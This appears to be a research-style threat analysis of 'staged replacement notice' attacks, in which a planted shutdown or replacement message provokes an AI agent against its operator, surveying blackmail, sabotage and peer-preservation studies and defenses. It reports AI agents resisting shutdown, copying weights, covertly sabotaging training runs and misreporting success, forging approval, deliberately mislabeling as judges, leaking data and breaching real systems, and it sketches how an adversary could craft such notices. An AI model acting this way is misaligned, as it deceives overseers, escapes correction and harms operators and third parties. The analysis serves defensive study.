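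Like the 2025 split, this comparison relies on the model's own sorting of the runs. Lynch and colleagues point out that the model that most often suspected an evaluation was also the only one that often sabotaged covertly, and that recognizing a test could explain both. A model might treat a dramatic scenario as a story and play the expected part, or misbehave because it thinks the researchers want it to. The title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* makes a claim of this kind.

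If Gemini 3.1 Pro committed sabotage because it suspected a test, the results overstate what it would do at work. The model covertly committed sabotage four times without voicing suspicion, which is some evidence against this explanation. The evidence is not strong, because the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

### A fake notice in a real company

An agent deployed in a real company already has real files and colleagues who answer their mail, so an adversary who plants a replacement notice doesn't have to fake a convincing company around it. If recognizing a test is part of what keeps a model's blackmail rate low, the same notice could work better there than in an experiment.

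For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic measured how realistic its audits were by comparing their transcripts with records of real coding sessions at the company. In some audits, another model invented everything, including the tools' responses. Others placed an invented scenario in a working coding environment, and a third kind started from a real session or reconstructed one. The third kind most closely resembles a staged attack, in which somebody adds a false element to real work.

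Anthropic measured suspicion in two ways. It looked for signs of suspicion in the model's activations, and it asked the model after each transcript how likely the transcript was to have come from an evaluation. Each measure's score was the probability that a randomly chosen audit would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen real session, so 0.5 would mean that the measure couldn't distinguish them.

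The activation-based measure and asking the model both identified the wholly invented audits well. The activation-based measure could not tell audits derived from real sessions apart from the sessions themselves. Asking the model worked better on those audits, but failed on invented scenarios in a working environment. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that real surroundings can hide at least some of the cues that reveal a test.

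Test recognition matters most for models with low measured rates of harmful behavior. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in almost every run of the original scenario, so the test could hardly have understated the danger. A later model that never blackmails in the same scenario might be safe, or it might have recognized a famous test. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 results suggest that both can be partly true, since suppressing the model's recognition of the test produced some harmful behavior, but usually less than the older model showed.

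But a planted notice can also make a real setting look like a test, and the attacker then loses the advantage of a real setting. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's features for fake or suspicious content became active when it read emails designed to provoke blackmail. Anthropic has published the scenario and its code, so later models may have seen descriptions of it in training. An agent that finds a sudden replacement, an imminent deadline and a compromising secret in a real inbox may conclude that it is in that experiment.

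The details that helped to produce blackmail, such as the deadline and the unreachable executive, also make the situation look staged. An adversary could plant a routine administrative notice instead, which would attract less suspicion but put less pressure on the agent. It might still lead to some kind of harm, because Claude Opus 4 often misbehaved to preserve itself even in Nostalgebraist's more realistic versions of the scenario.

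In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, as quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, Anthropic predicts that suspicion of a trick will rarely lead the model to refuse real work. The company adds that if a real case looks outlandish, doubting it is safer than going along with potentially harmful actions. With a staged notice, the doubt would be justified, because somebody has fabricated the message to see what the agent will do.

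An agent that doubts a replacement notice should still treat the company as real. It then has good reason to report the message and continue its work carefully. If it decides that the company is fake too, it may stop caring how its actions affect the people there. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was in an evaluation. If an agent wrongly reached that conclusion while handling real email, any threat it sent would go to a real person.

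### Taking real targets for simulated ones

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These evaluations are supposed to give a model simulated targets, so the models may have assumed the organizations' computers were simulated.

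This would be the opposite of the error people worry about in the blackmail tests, because a model would cause real harm while believing that nothing was real. However, no one has confirmed what the models believed about their targets. A model could also have recognized that a target was real and attacked it because the task seemed to require it, or never considered whether the target was real.

The September system card provides better evidence that the error is possible. Anthropic added a measure of seriously harmful actions that a model takes after concluding that its situation isn't real, when it might be. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the July breaches, was significantly more likely to cause harm here than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1. Another model scores the actions for frequency or severity, so we can't convert the results into a percentage of runs. In the same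 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic also measured what it calls motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion suits its task. A model that can complete its task only by attacking a particular computer has a reason to decide that the computer is simulated, because that removes the main objection to the attack. If models reason this way, their inclination to act may partly shape what they say they believe about whether a situation is real. This is another reason not to treat the 55 and 6.5 percent figures as evidence that those beliefs caused the behavior.

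The findings on Qwen3-32B suggest why cybersecurity evaluations would be especially prone to this mistake. These evaluations measure ability, and a model that suspects an ability test is more likely to comply. An office agent that receives a replacement notice is more likely to suspect a test of its ethics, which gives it a reason to behave well. An adversary who wanted to exploit an agent's doubt that a situation is real would therefore probably do better with a message that made harmful work look like an exercise. That would be a different attack, because the agent would be trying to complete a supposed exercise rather than reacting to a threat of replacement or a goal conflict.

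Operators know when a deployment is real, so they can tell that an agent is wrong if it writes that it is probably in a simulation. Ordinary software can search the agent's reasoning for such statements and pause the agent before its next action, though it would miss any suspicion the agent doesn't write down.

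## Whether current models still respond

The highest blackmail rates in the 2025 study came from models that their developers have since replaced, so a staged notice sent today would mostly reach newer models. Whether these still respond depends greatly on the developer. Anthropic reports that its recent models never blackmail anyone in the original scenario, while some other developers' models still do so in most runs. In 2026, researchers also found new scenarios in which models that no longer blackmail anyone act against their operators in other ways.

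### What Anthropic changed

Kutasov and colleagues traced the 2025 results to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. The great majority of the examples meant to teach the Claude 4 models good behavior were ordinary chats without tools. The models had learned what to refuse in conversation but had little training in how to behave when they controlled an email account.

The researchers think that in situations safety training hasn't covered, a model falls back on what it learned in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of existing text. That text includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that behave badly. They think the model then treats the blackmail scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and does what it predicts an AI in such a story would do. Hubinger gave a similar explanation in 2025.

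The researchers also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded bad behavior. When they put a smaller model through a reduced version of that training, its rate of harmful behavior fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had encouraged the behavior, the rate should have risen.

A test with different names also supports the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4 played an AI that could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate under the name Claude was still quite high. Some of the safety training had apparently taught the model how Claude behaves without teaching it to behave that way in every role.

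This could matter because many companies give their agents custom names. The test used a 2025 model, so the effect may be smaller in current models. But Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still answered questions about values differently depending on whether the researchers asked what it thought or what Claude thought.

Kutasov and colleagues' first remedy was to train on scenarios like the test. They generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and could act unethically to achieve it or to avoid a shutdown. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model had resisted. This lowered the average rate of harmful behavior across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 percent.

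Next, the researchers added a temporary system prompt while the model wrote the example responses, instructing it to think carefully about ethics and to leave important decisions to people. They deleted that prompt before training, so the examples showed a model reasoning this way without being told to. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

The best result came from examples that looked much less like the test. In these, a user has an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain or lose.

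| Examples added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average harmful behavior in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| It resists and explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| It advises a user who has a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

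The advice worked only when it was high quality. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

In a separate experiment, researchers tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining by training it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. This cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a model at an earlier stage of training, so they aren't comparable with the rates in the table. The improvement persisted through the later training before release.

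Kutasov and colleagues give an example of a model's reasoning about the blackmail scenario after training on the advice. The model lists five options, including blackmail and reporting the affair to the executive's superiors, and decides to accept the shutdown. One reason it gives is that the company's leadership approved the shutdown through a proper process.

An adversary could write a replacement notice that makes the process look improper. That might weaken the model's appeal to proper process, but the model also gave reasons that don't depend on who ordered the shutdown, such as that it is wrong to use someone's private life against them. If models really rely on those reasons, a more sinister notice shouldn't lead them to blackmail again. A single published example can't show how often models rely on them.

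### What the perfect scores cover

According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic-misalignment evaluation, meaning it never blackmails anyone during the test.

They also warn that a developer can score well on the test by training on similar scenarios without fixing the underlying problem. When they tried this, the model misbehaved less in the blackmail and sabotage tests but did no better in a broader set of audits. This is worse than having no effect, because the developer loses a warning sign while the model remains about as likely to misbehave elsewhere.

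Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Lynch and colleagues also report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal recognition that it was being tested.

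Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weak evidence too, since that model clearly suspected a test.

The scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and later models are more informative because Anthropic didn't train those models on imitations of the test, but their pretraining data may have included descriptions of the scenario. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 avoid this problem because Anthropic finished pretraining that model before publishing the study. They are therefore better evidence that the new training methods work than the later scores are, although they come from Anthropic, which sells the models.

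*From 8B to Frontier*, an independent study, found almost no harmful behavior in recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepSeek V4 Flash still blackmailed about as often as Claude Opus 4 had a year earlier, so at least one current model still responds in this scenario.

A perfect blackmail score is also weak evidence about other unauthorized actions. After disclosing three breaches of real organizations in July 2026, Anthropic found a fourth, which its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the released version of that model has a perfect score. No replacement notice provoked these incidents, so they aren't evidence for the attack, but they show that a developer can miss a breach even when searching for one.

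### A planned change to another model

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures instead of repeating the old scenario. They wrote simulated deployments and used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model plays the people and software that another model interacts with. When they found a striking transcript, they ran the same scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models, and GPT-5.5 classified the results.

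The scenario that most resembles a staged notice takes place in an AI laboratory, where the agent runs experiments for a research team. When it starts work, it reads the team's messages and learns that the team will alter a model in training by removing the internal features that model uses to examine its own states. The agent also finds that it has already objected, arguing that the altered model could no longer say that it withdrew its consent. The project lead has overruled the objection and restricted the agent's right to post. The run is due to start that night.

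In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe at length, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the run would alert the team, who would probably just restart it. It looked for a less visible method and found that the training program would load a stored file without checking whether it was the approved one. It substituted a file of zeros. The program then ran for three hours and produced normal-looking logs, but made none of the changes the team wanted. The agent reported success and disclosed the substitution only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

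Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, acted covertly once in 20 runs, when it made a backup without disclosing it. The other ten models committed no covert sabotage in 200 runs.

Those ten models still interfered openly in roughly a third of their runs. They put the experiment on hold or changed its files without permission, and told the team they had done so. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in seven and DeepSeek V4 in eight. A team can reverse an open intervention much more easily than a hidden one, but the agent has still overridden its operator because of something it read.

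This shows that news about a model's future can still lead current agents to act against their operators, but not that one message from outside could do it. According to the system prompt, the agent had worked on the project for two months and had effectively become the team's technical lead. The messages included the agent's own past objections and a dispute among its colleagues. An outsider would have to forge much of that history, or find an agent that had already taken a side in a real dispute.

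There is also no published comparison with a harmless experiment in the same setting, so the main evidence that the planned change caused the sabotage is Gemini 3.1 Pro's own reasoning.

In another scenario, the agent discovered that its company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and leadership dismissed its concerns. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to send confidential information outside the company in three of 20 runs, even though it had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Six other models tried once each, and the remaining six never did. However, the agent in this scenario was responding to apparent wrongdoing and did not face replacement.

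### One sentence about training

Lynch and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment that varied a single sentence. They asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help run a mass surveillance system. The judge had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

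In one version, the prompt said that the developer would use transcripts with the correct label to discourage similar behavior in future models, so an honest judge would help train the refusals away. In the reversed version, the prompt said the developer would use transcripts with the wrong label instead. The third version omitted this sentence. Each figure below is the percentage of wrong labels in 90 attempts (a dash means the text gives no figure).

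| Judge | Correct label would discourage refusals | No sentence about use | Wrong label would discourage refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6 | 27.8 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | 18.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 25.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2 | 22.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 38.9 | – |

Reversing the sentence raised the rate from 16.7 to 85.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and from 3.3 to 74.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The middle column is the right baseline for measuring the effect of adding the threatening sentence to a prompt that had none. Compared with that baseline, the increase is smaller but still more than 55 percentage points for both models.

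The sentence resembles a notice of a changed mission because it states that the developer will train future models to drop something the judge cares about. In some of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 applied this to itself, referring to "training future versions of me". The judges responded with false answers, mostly without saying that they objected.

But the sentence was in the prompt, beside the judge's instructions, where an outsider can't normally write. A judge has good reason to believe a claim about its own work when it appears in its prompt, and much less reason when it appears in a stranger's email. The experiment therefore shows how strongly current models can react to such news once they believe it, but not whether an outsider could get them to believe it.

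Another case is slightly closer to planted text. In a simulated coding job, Claude Opus 4.7 read in the project's documentation how the labels would be used, then submitted false ones. In similar runs, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the transcripts accurately. These are individual runs, so they show only that the behavior can occur without the sentence being in the prompt. An adversary would still need to be able to edit the documentation.

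The judges gave fewer wrong answers when they could choose an answer that meant "decline to label". Claude Mythos Preview's wrong answers fell to 4.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8's to 16.7 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong label in 26.7 percent of attempts. This fits Wiser Human's finding that agents do less harm when they have a legitimate way to object, though it also shows that having the option isn't always enough.

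Models from other developers mislabeled between 1.1 and 14.4 percent of the transcripts in the version with the threatening sentence. This doesn't mean they are more reliable judges in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about topics that Claude models tend to find morally important. Someone who wanted to provoke a different model would presumably look for what that model finds important, which may not be its own survival.

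### Agents that learn of their own shutdown or restriction

Two smaller case studies, both of Gemini 3.1 Pro, involve an agent whose own position is at risk. Lynch and colleagues give no rates for either.

The first scenario is based on the MJ Rathbun incident. The agent contributes code to public software projects and is instructed to comply gracefully if its operator shuts it down. The operator then asks it to close its open contributions, write a final post and send a summary. The agent's first reaction was that it needed to back itself up. It copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make their own copies. When the operator told it to take the backup down, it removed the public request and secretly created another copy.

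A plain instruction to accept shutdown worked well on most models in Palisade's tests, but it failed in at least one run with a model from 2026. In that run, the news of the shutdown came from the real operator. A forged shutdown order might produce the same response, and the operator's files would then end up in public.

In the other case, the agent worked in cybersecurity and read messages about an upcoming review that might limit its autonomy. Then, before boarding a flight, its supervisor told it to think like an attacker and install whatever would make the company harder to breach. The agent put unauthorized security procedures in place and forged approval in the supervisor's name. It deleted files after learning that it could lose some of its access for making unauthorized changes.

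A message about a coming review is much less dramatic than a 5 p.m. shutdown, and real companies send such messages all the time. If the review prompted the forgery, a staged notice could be ordinary and still work. But the supervisor's very permissive instructions could also explain much of the behavior, and one transcript isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

### When the threatened model is a colleague

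In another set of experiments, the notice concerned a different AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model under test had to grade another agent's work or manage the files on a server that held that agent's weights. If it did the job properly, somebody would shut the other agent down or delete it.

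All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, although nobody had asked them to. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or behaved honestly only when they thought someone was monitoring them. They had learned about the agent from company files or from a stored memory that described how well the two had worked together.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had a good history with the other agent. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other agent's weights in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing to finish tasks that would lead to the shutdown and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal.

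Knowing about another agent also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials when it knew of another agent and in 1 percent when it didn't. Testing an agent alone could therefore underestimate how often it would resist shutdown in a company that runs several agents together.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), confirmed the direction of the main result in most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original setup. Google may have changed the model without announcing it. If so, a rate measured for a model served over the internet can go out of date even though the model's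 name stays the same.

The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as the AI, so they were probably not acting out of loyalty to other AIs. They may have been reluctant to cause what they saw as harm to a colleague. This makes the behavior less sinister but gives an adversary more options, since a false notice about almost anyone's future might affect how an agent does its job.

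However, the agent that caused harm in these tests already controlled what happened to the other agent. A fake notice about another system would have little effect on an agent that neither grades that system nor manages its files. An outsider would also struggle to invent a long record of good cooperation, although models gave some protection even to agents that had treated them badly.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* compares the results with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those agents had set up an unapproved message board and helped each other. The comparison is loose, because agents can help each other with a task without trying to save each other from shutdown.

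The replication also includes an experiment that bears on Anthropic's warning about training. It measured the four kinds of misbehavior in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three successive stages of its later training. The sum of the rates hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points), but copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who had tested only for copied weights would have reported a large improvement. This result comes from one small model and may not apply to Anthropic's later models, which improved on broad audits as well as on blackmail.

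### Realistic tests without a provocation

Evidence from Google DeepMind suggests that much of the behavior depends on the operator's instructions. According to Kahn, the company's team found in March 2026 research that self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. The team added that companies almost never stress this in practice.

In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment-research software, with opportunities to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted, and they rarely suspected a test. Some schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to act on their own goals or gave them a hidden goal.

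This setting is the most realistic in any of the 2026 studies, and the result is reassuring about ordinary work. But a staged notice is meant to provoke, and a model that doesn't scheme unprompted could still respond to one. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in nearly every run of the laboratory scenario, where the messages gave it a reason to. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no language stressing the goal, so removing such language doesn't prevent every kind of misbehavior.

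If the Google DeepMind results hold for other developers' models, an operator could considerably reduce its risk by describing the agent's job plainly and leaving out language about pursuing goals at all costs.

### What a zero proves

Many of the encouraging results above are zeros, and a zero can mean quite different things depending on the number of runs. Lynch and colleagues use Wilson intervals, a standard way to show which true rates are compatible with a result. When a model shows no harmful behavior in n runs, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is

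z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

For 20 runs this gives 3.84 / 23.84, or about 16 percent.

| Runs without harm | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

The limit for 100 runs is a little above the 3 percent given earlier for the 2025 control runs because the Wilson interval is slightly more conservative. A test of 20 runs proves little, since a model that commits sabotage in one of every 20 runs on average would still show none in 36 percent of such tests.

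The ten models that committed no covert sabotage had 200 runs between them, so their average sabotage rate is probably below 2 percent. An individual model's rate could still be higher. If nine had a true rate of zero and the tenth had a rate of 10 percent, the tenth would still have a 12 percent chance of showing no sabotage in its runs.

More runs can narrow the interval, but only for the scenario tested. Suppose a model would do harm in only one of every 100 scenarios. A developer who picked one scenario at random would probably find no harm, even after a million runs. An adversary who tried 300 randomly chosen scenarios would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that worked.

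Real adversaries can revise a message until it works, as the attacker did with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's planted emails, so the messages they send aren't chosen at random. Usually, though, they can revise only in tests before the real attack.

Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5.5 committed covert sabotage in the laboratory scenario, but Claude Opus 4.5's result is stronger evidence because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly by revising it against that model and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They hadn't adjusted it to GPT-5.5. They warn that a low rate for a model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have worked on it.

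An operator would learn more by having skilled people try to write a notice that works on the operator's own agent, with its real instructions and permissions, and record how long they need. If they find one in an afternoon, the agent isn't safe to deploy with those permissions, whatever its score on the published scenario. If they fail after several weeks, that doesn't prove the agent is safe, but it is much better evidence than 20 clean runs of a well-known test.

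## What an adversary would gain, and the military case

The sixth premise is that the harm an agent does after reading a staged notice is useful to the adversary, who usually has a specific goal.

### Commands and provocations

An adversary can specify the harmful act with an injected command, but a staged notice leaves the choice to the agent, and agents choose differently from run to run. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, agents that caused harm usually threatened the executive privately, but one wrote to his wife instead and another emailed all the staff. An adversary who wanted a public scandal would have gained little from the private threat, and one who wanted leverage over the executive would have lost it once the staff knew his secret.

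Lynch and colleagues saw similar variety in GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. They simulated an agent on the laptop of a startup founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the agent sent the investors a figure that concealed the payment and later removed the payment from a company file. In another, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, passed details to the lawyer handling the closure, and warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop. Nobody had threatened to replace the agent, so these runs show only how much one model's choices can vary within a scenario. But an outsider who wanted the company's files would not have received them in any of the three runs.

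For most thefts, a command or forged data works better than a staged replacement notice. The notice becomes more attractive when the operator's defenses stop commands, as defenses nearly always did in Choi and colleagues' tests.

### When provocation could still pay

Almost any harm the agent does to the operator would serve an adversary who only wants disruption. In the AI laboratory scenario, even models that never covertly sabotaged the experiment often halted or altered it openly. That would have been enough for a rival who wanted to delay the experiment by a day.

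An adversary can benefit from a leak by posing as a recipient the agent might choose, such as a regulator or a competitor that seems to share the goal the operator has abandoned. Several models leaked to an apparent competitor in the 2025 tests. But the adversary has to supply an address and invite the agent to use it, which makes the message look more like an ordinary fraudulent request.

Some adversaries would also want the harm to look like a malfunction. An investigator who finds a planted command in an agent's logs knows that somebody attacked the agent, but a note about a software migration may lead the investigator to blame the agent's developer. The Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US explain in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) why such investigations are difficult. An agent can act differently on prompts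 that appear identical, and its logs may be long, repetitive and loosely structured.

A competitor or a hostile state might also gain if the operator withdrew a useful system. One embarrassing email from the agent could be enough to prompt this, even if it did little direct damage. But this depends on the operator blaming the agent, so an operator who quickly finds the planted notice has less reason to withdraw the system.

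### The odds of one attempt and of a thousand

Suppose the agent reads a notice with probability 0.5 and believes it with probability 0.5. The other necessary conditions are present with probability 0.2, the agent then acts harmfully with probability 0.1, and its permissions allow the action with probability 0.5. Each value assumes that the earlier steps have gone the adversary's way, and all five are invented to show how the arithmetic works. One attempt succeeds with probability

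0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0025,

or 0.25 percent. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^1000 ≈ 0.92.

This counts any harm as a success. If only one harmful act in five gave the adversary what they wanted, the chance of success would fall to 0.05 percent for a single attempt and about 39 percent over 1,000 attempts.

The weakest assumption here is that attempts are independent. If a company's mailbox holds no usable secret on the first attempt, it probably won't hold one on the second, and the company's permissions and model will usually be the same too. In the table, the average success rate stays at 0.25 percent per attempt, but some of the factors are fixed for all 1,000 messages to one company.

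| What stays the same across all 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% |
| Whether the other conditions are present | 20% |
| The conditions and the agent's permissions | 10% |
| The conditions, the permissions and whether the model responds to the notice | 1% |

In the last row, 99 of every 100 companies are immune no matter how many messages they receive, and the other is almost certain to be harmed. A real model's response would vary more from run to run, so the actual risk is probably between the extremes.

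Repetition also gives the operator more chances to detect the attack. Suppose staff report 5 percent of the notices, and the operator blocks the rest after the first report. The chance that a harmful act comes before the first report is then 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.05), or about 5 percent, even if attempts are otherwise independent.

An adversary could avoid some of these problems by sending one notice to each of 1,000 companies. Their mailboxes and permissions differ, but many may use the same model. If that model has a one-in-ten chance of responding to the notice at all, the adversary has about a 10 percent chance of harming at least one company. If the model does respond, the adversary can expect to harm about 25. A shared weakness makes success less likely than separate weaknesses would, but a successful attack harms many more companies.

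The operator has most control over the last factor. Training and warnings are meant to change what an agent believes or how it reacts, and the adversary's text can work against both. A permission limit enforced by conventional software works whatever the agent believes. If the agent can't send email outside the company, it can't email a threat to an outsider, even if it is convinced that it will soon be replaced.

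Human approval works similarly, provided the approver reads the actual message and not just the agent's description of it. If approvers let through one harmful action in 50, and there is no other permission limit, the last factor falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The chance of a success in 1,000 independent attempts then falls from 92 to about 10 percent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval for actions such as system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This matters because a notice that affected the agent's judgment could also affect whether it asks for approval.

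Neither measure stops harm that the agent can do within its ordinary duties, such as working slowly or quietly submitting bad work.

### What happened with MJ Rathbun

The agent MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code, had no such approval step. Shambaugh investigated the incident in a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. One of them, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to answer them itself. The operator claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication.

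The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging and long-term memory. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let humans or AI intimidate it, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. As with the line about goals in Anthropic's scenario, a short instruction may have made conflict more likely even though it didn't call for any harm.

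Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's activity record, also published on The Shamblog, shows that the attack came eight hours into a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity at regular intervals, day and night. This is good evidence that software produced most of the activity, but the operator could still have sent one instruction. Because the operator's account is unverified, the 75 percent figure is the estimate of one person, who was well informed but also the victim.

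The incident is relevant to what an adversary would gain because it harmed Shambaugh, who had obstructed the agent, more than it harmed the operator. Willison (2026) quotes the comment in which the agent linked to its post and told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder." The operator remained anonymous, whereas a company running such an agent under its own name would have had more to lose.

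Provoking the agent also required no lie, because Shambaugh's rejection was genuine. Anybody who runs a software project can reject a contribution, so an adversary might need only an ordinary refusal to provoke such an agent, and no check on authenticity would catch it. But MJ Rathbun attacked the person who refused it, so the adversary would probably become the target.

The agent later apologized and, according to The Shamblog, made no other attacks. The operator kept it running for six days after the post. Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, and its account on GitHub, where it had offered its code, then became inactive. An operator could therefore realistically withdraw an agent after a public incident, at least if the agent was an experiment that nobody's business depended on.

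### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

*Agents of Chaos*, which described the impostor on Discord, provides more evidence from agents with real tools. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of OpenClaw agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access. The study looked for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how often agents fail.

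The researchers got a lot of data just by asking. One of them, who didn't own the agent, complained about a lost email, claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent messages. The agent returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and later the contents of nine emails that weren't his. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the full email containing it. An adversary who can get specific data by asking has little reason to provoke an agent and hope it leaks the right thing.

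In one case, an agent did cause disruption out of proportion to what an outsider wanted. A researcher who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and the reset cut the agent off from its mail. The secret remained in the mailbox on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand.

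The same study also contains evidence that provoking agents may not work. The agents had scheduled check-ins that let them act on their own, but they rarely used these to pursue a goal. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. A notice that gives no instructions would therefore be a poor way to provoke agents like these.

These experiments left out many ordinary protections. The researchers deliberately gave untrusted people direct access to the agents' communication channels, which OpenClaw's developers advise against. In the cases described above, the researchers made requests of the agents and did not tell them that a replacement was coming.

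So neither the MJ Rathbun incident nor any of these cases is a recorded staged-replacement attack. Even if no attacks had been recorded, that would be only weak evidence that nobody had tried one, because an operator who mistook the harm for a malfunction would not report it as an attack.

### Agents in defense

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the Five Eyes guidance on AI agents. The guidance's introduction describes agents as increasingly operating in defense and supporting mission-critical capabilities, but the guidance doesn't identify particular military systems. The introduction also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent control weapons or a network that a military operation depended on. Mission-critical work is rarely low-risk, so some defense organizations may already be going further than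 the agencies advise.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to keep adopting AI for cyber defense, but to start with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy and privileges gradually.

The May guidance warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. Under a separate heading, it lists ways for outsiders to manipulate agents, such as prompt injection and corrupted training data. A staged-replacement attack could combine the two, with an outsider using a false shutdown notice to trigger the agent's own deceptive behavior.

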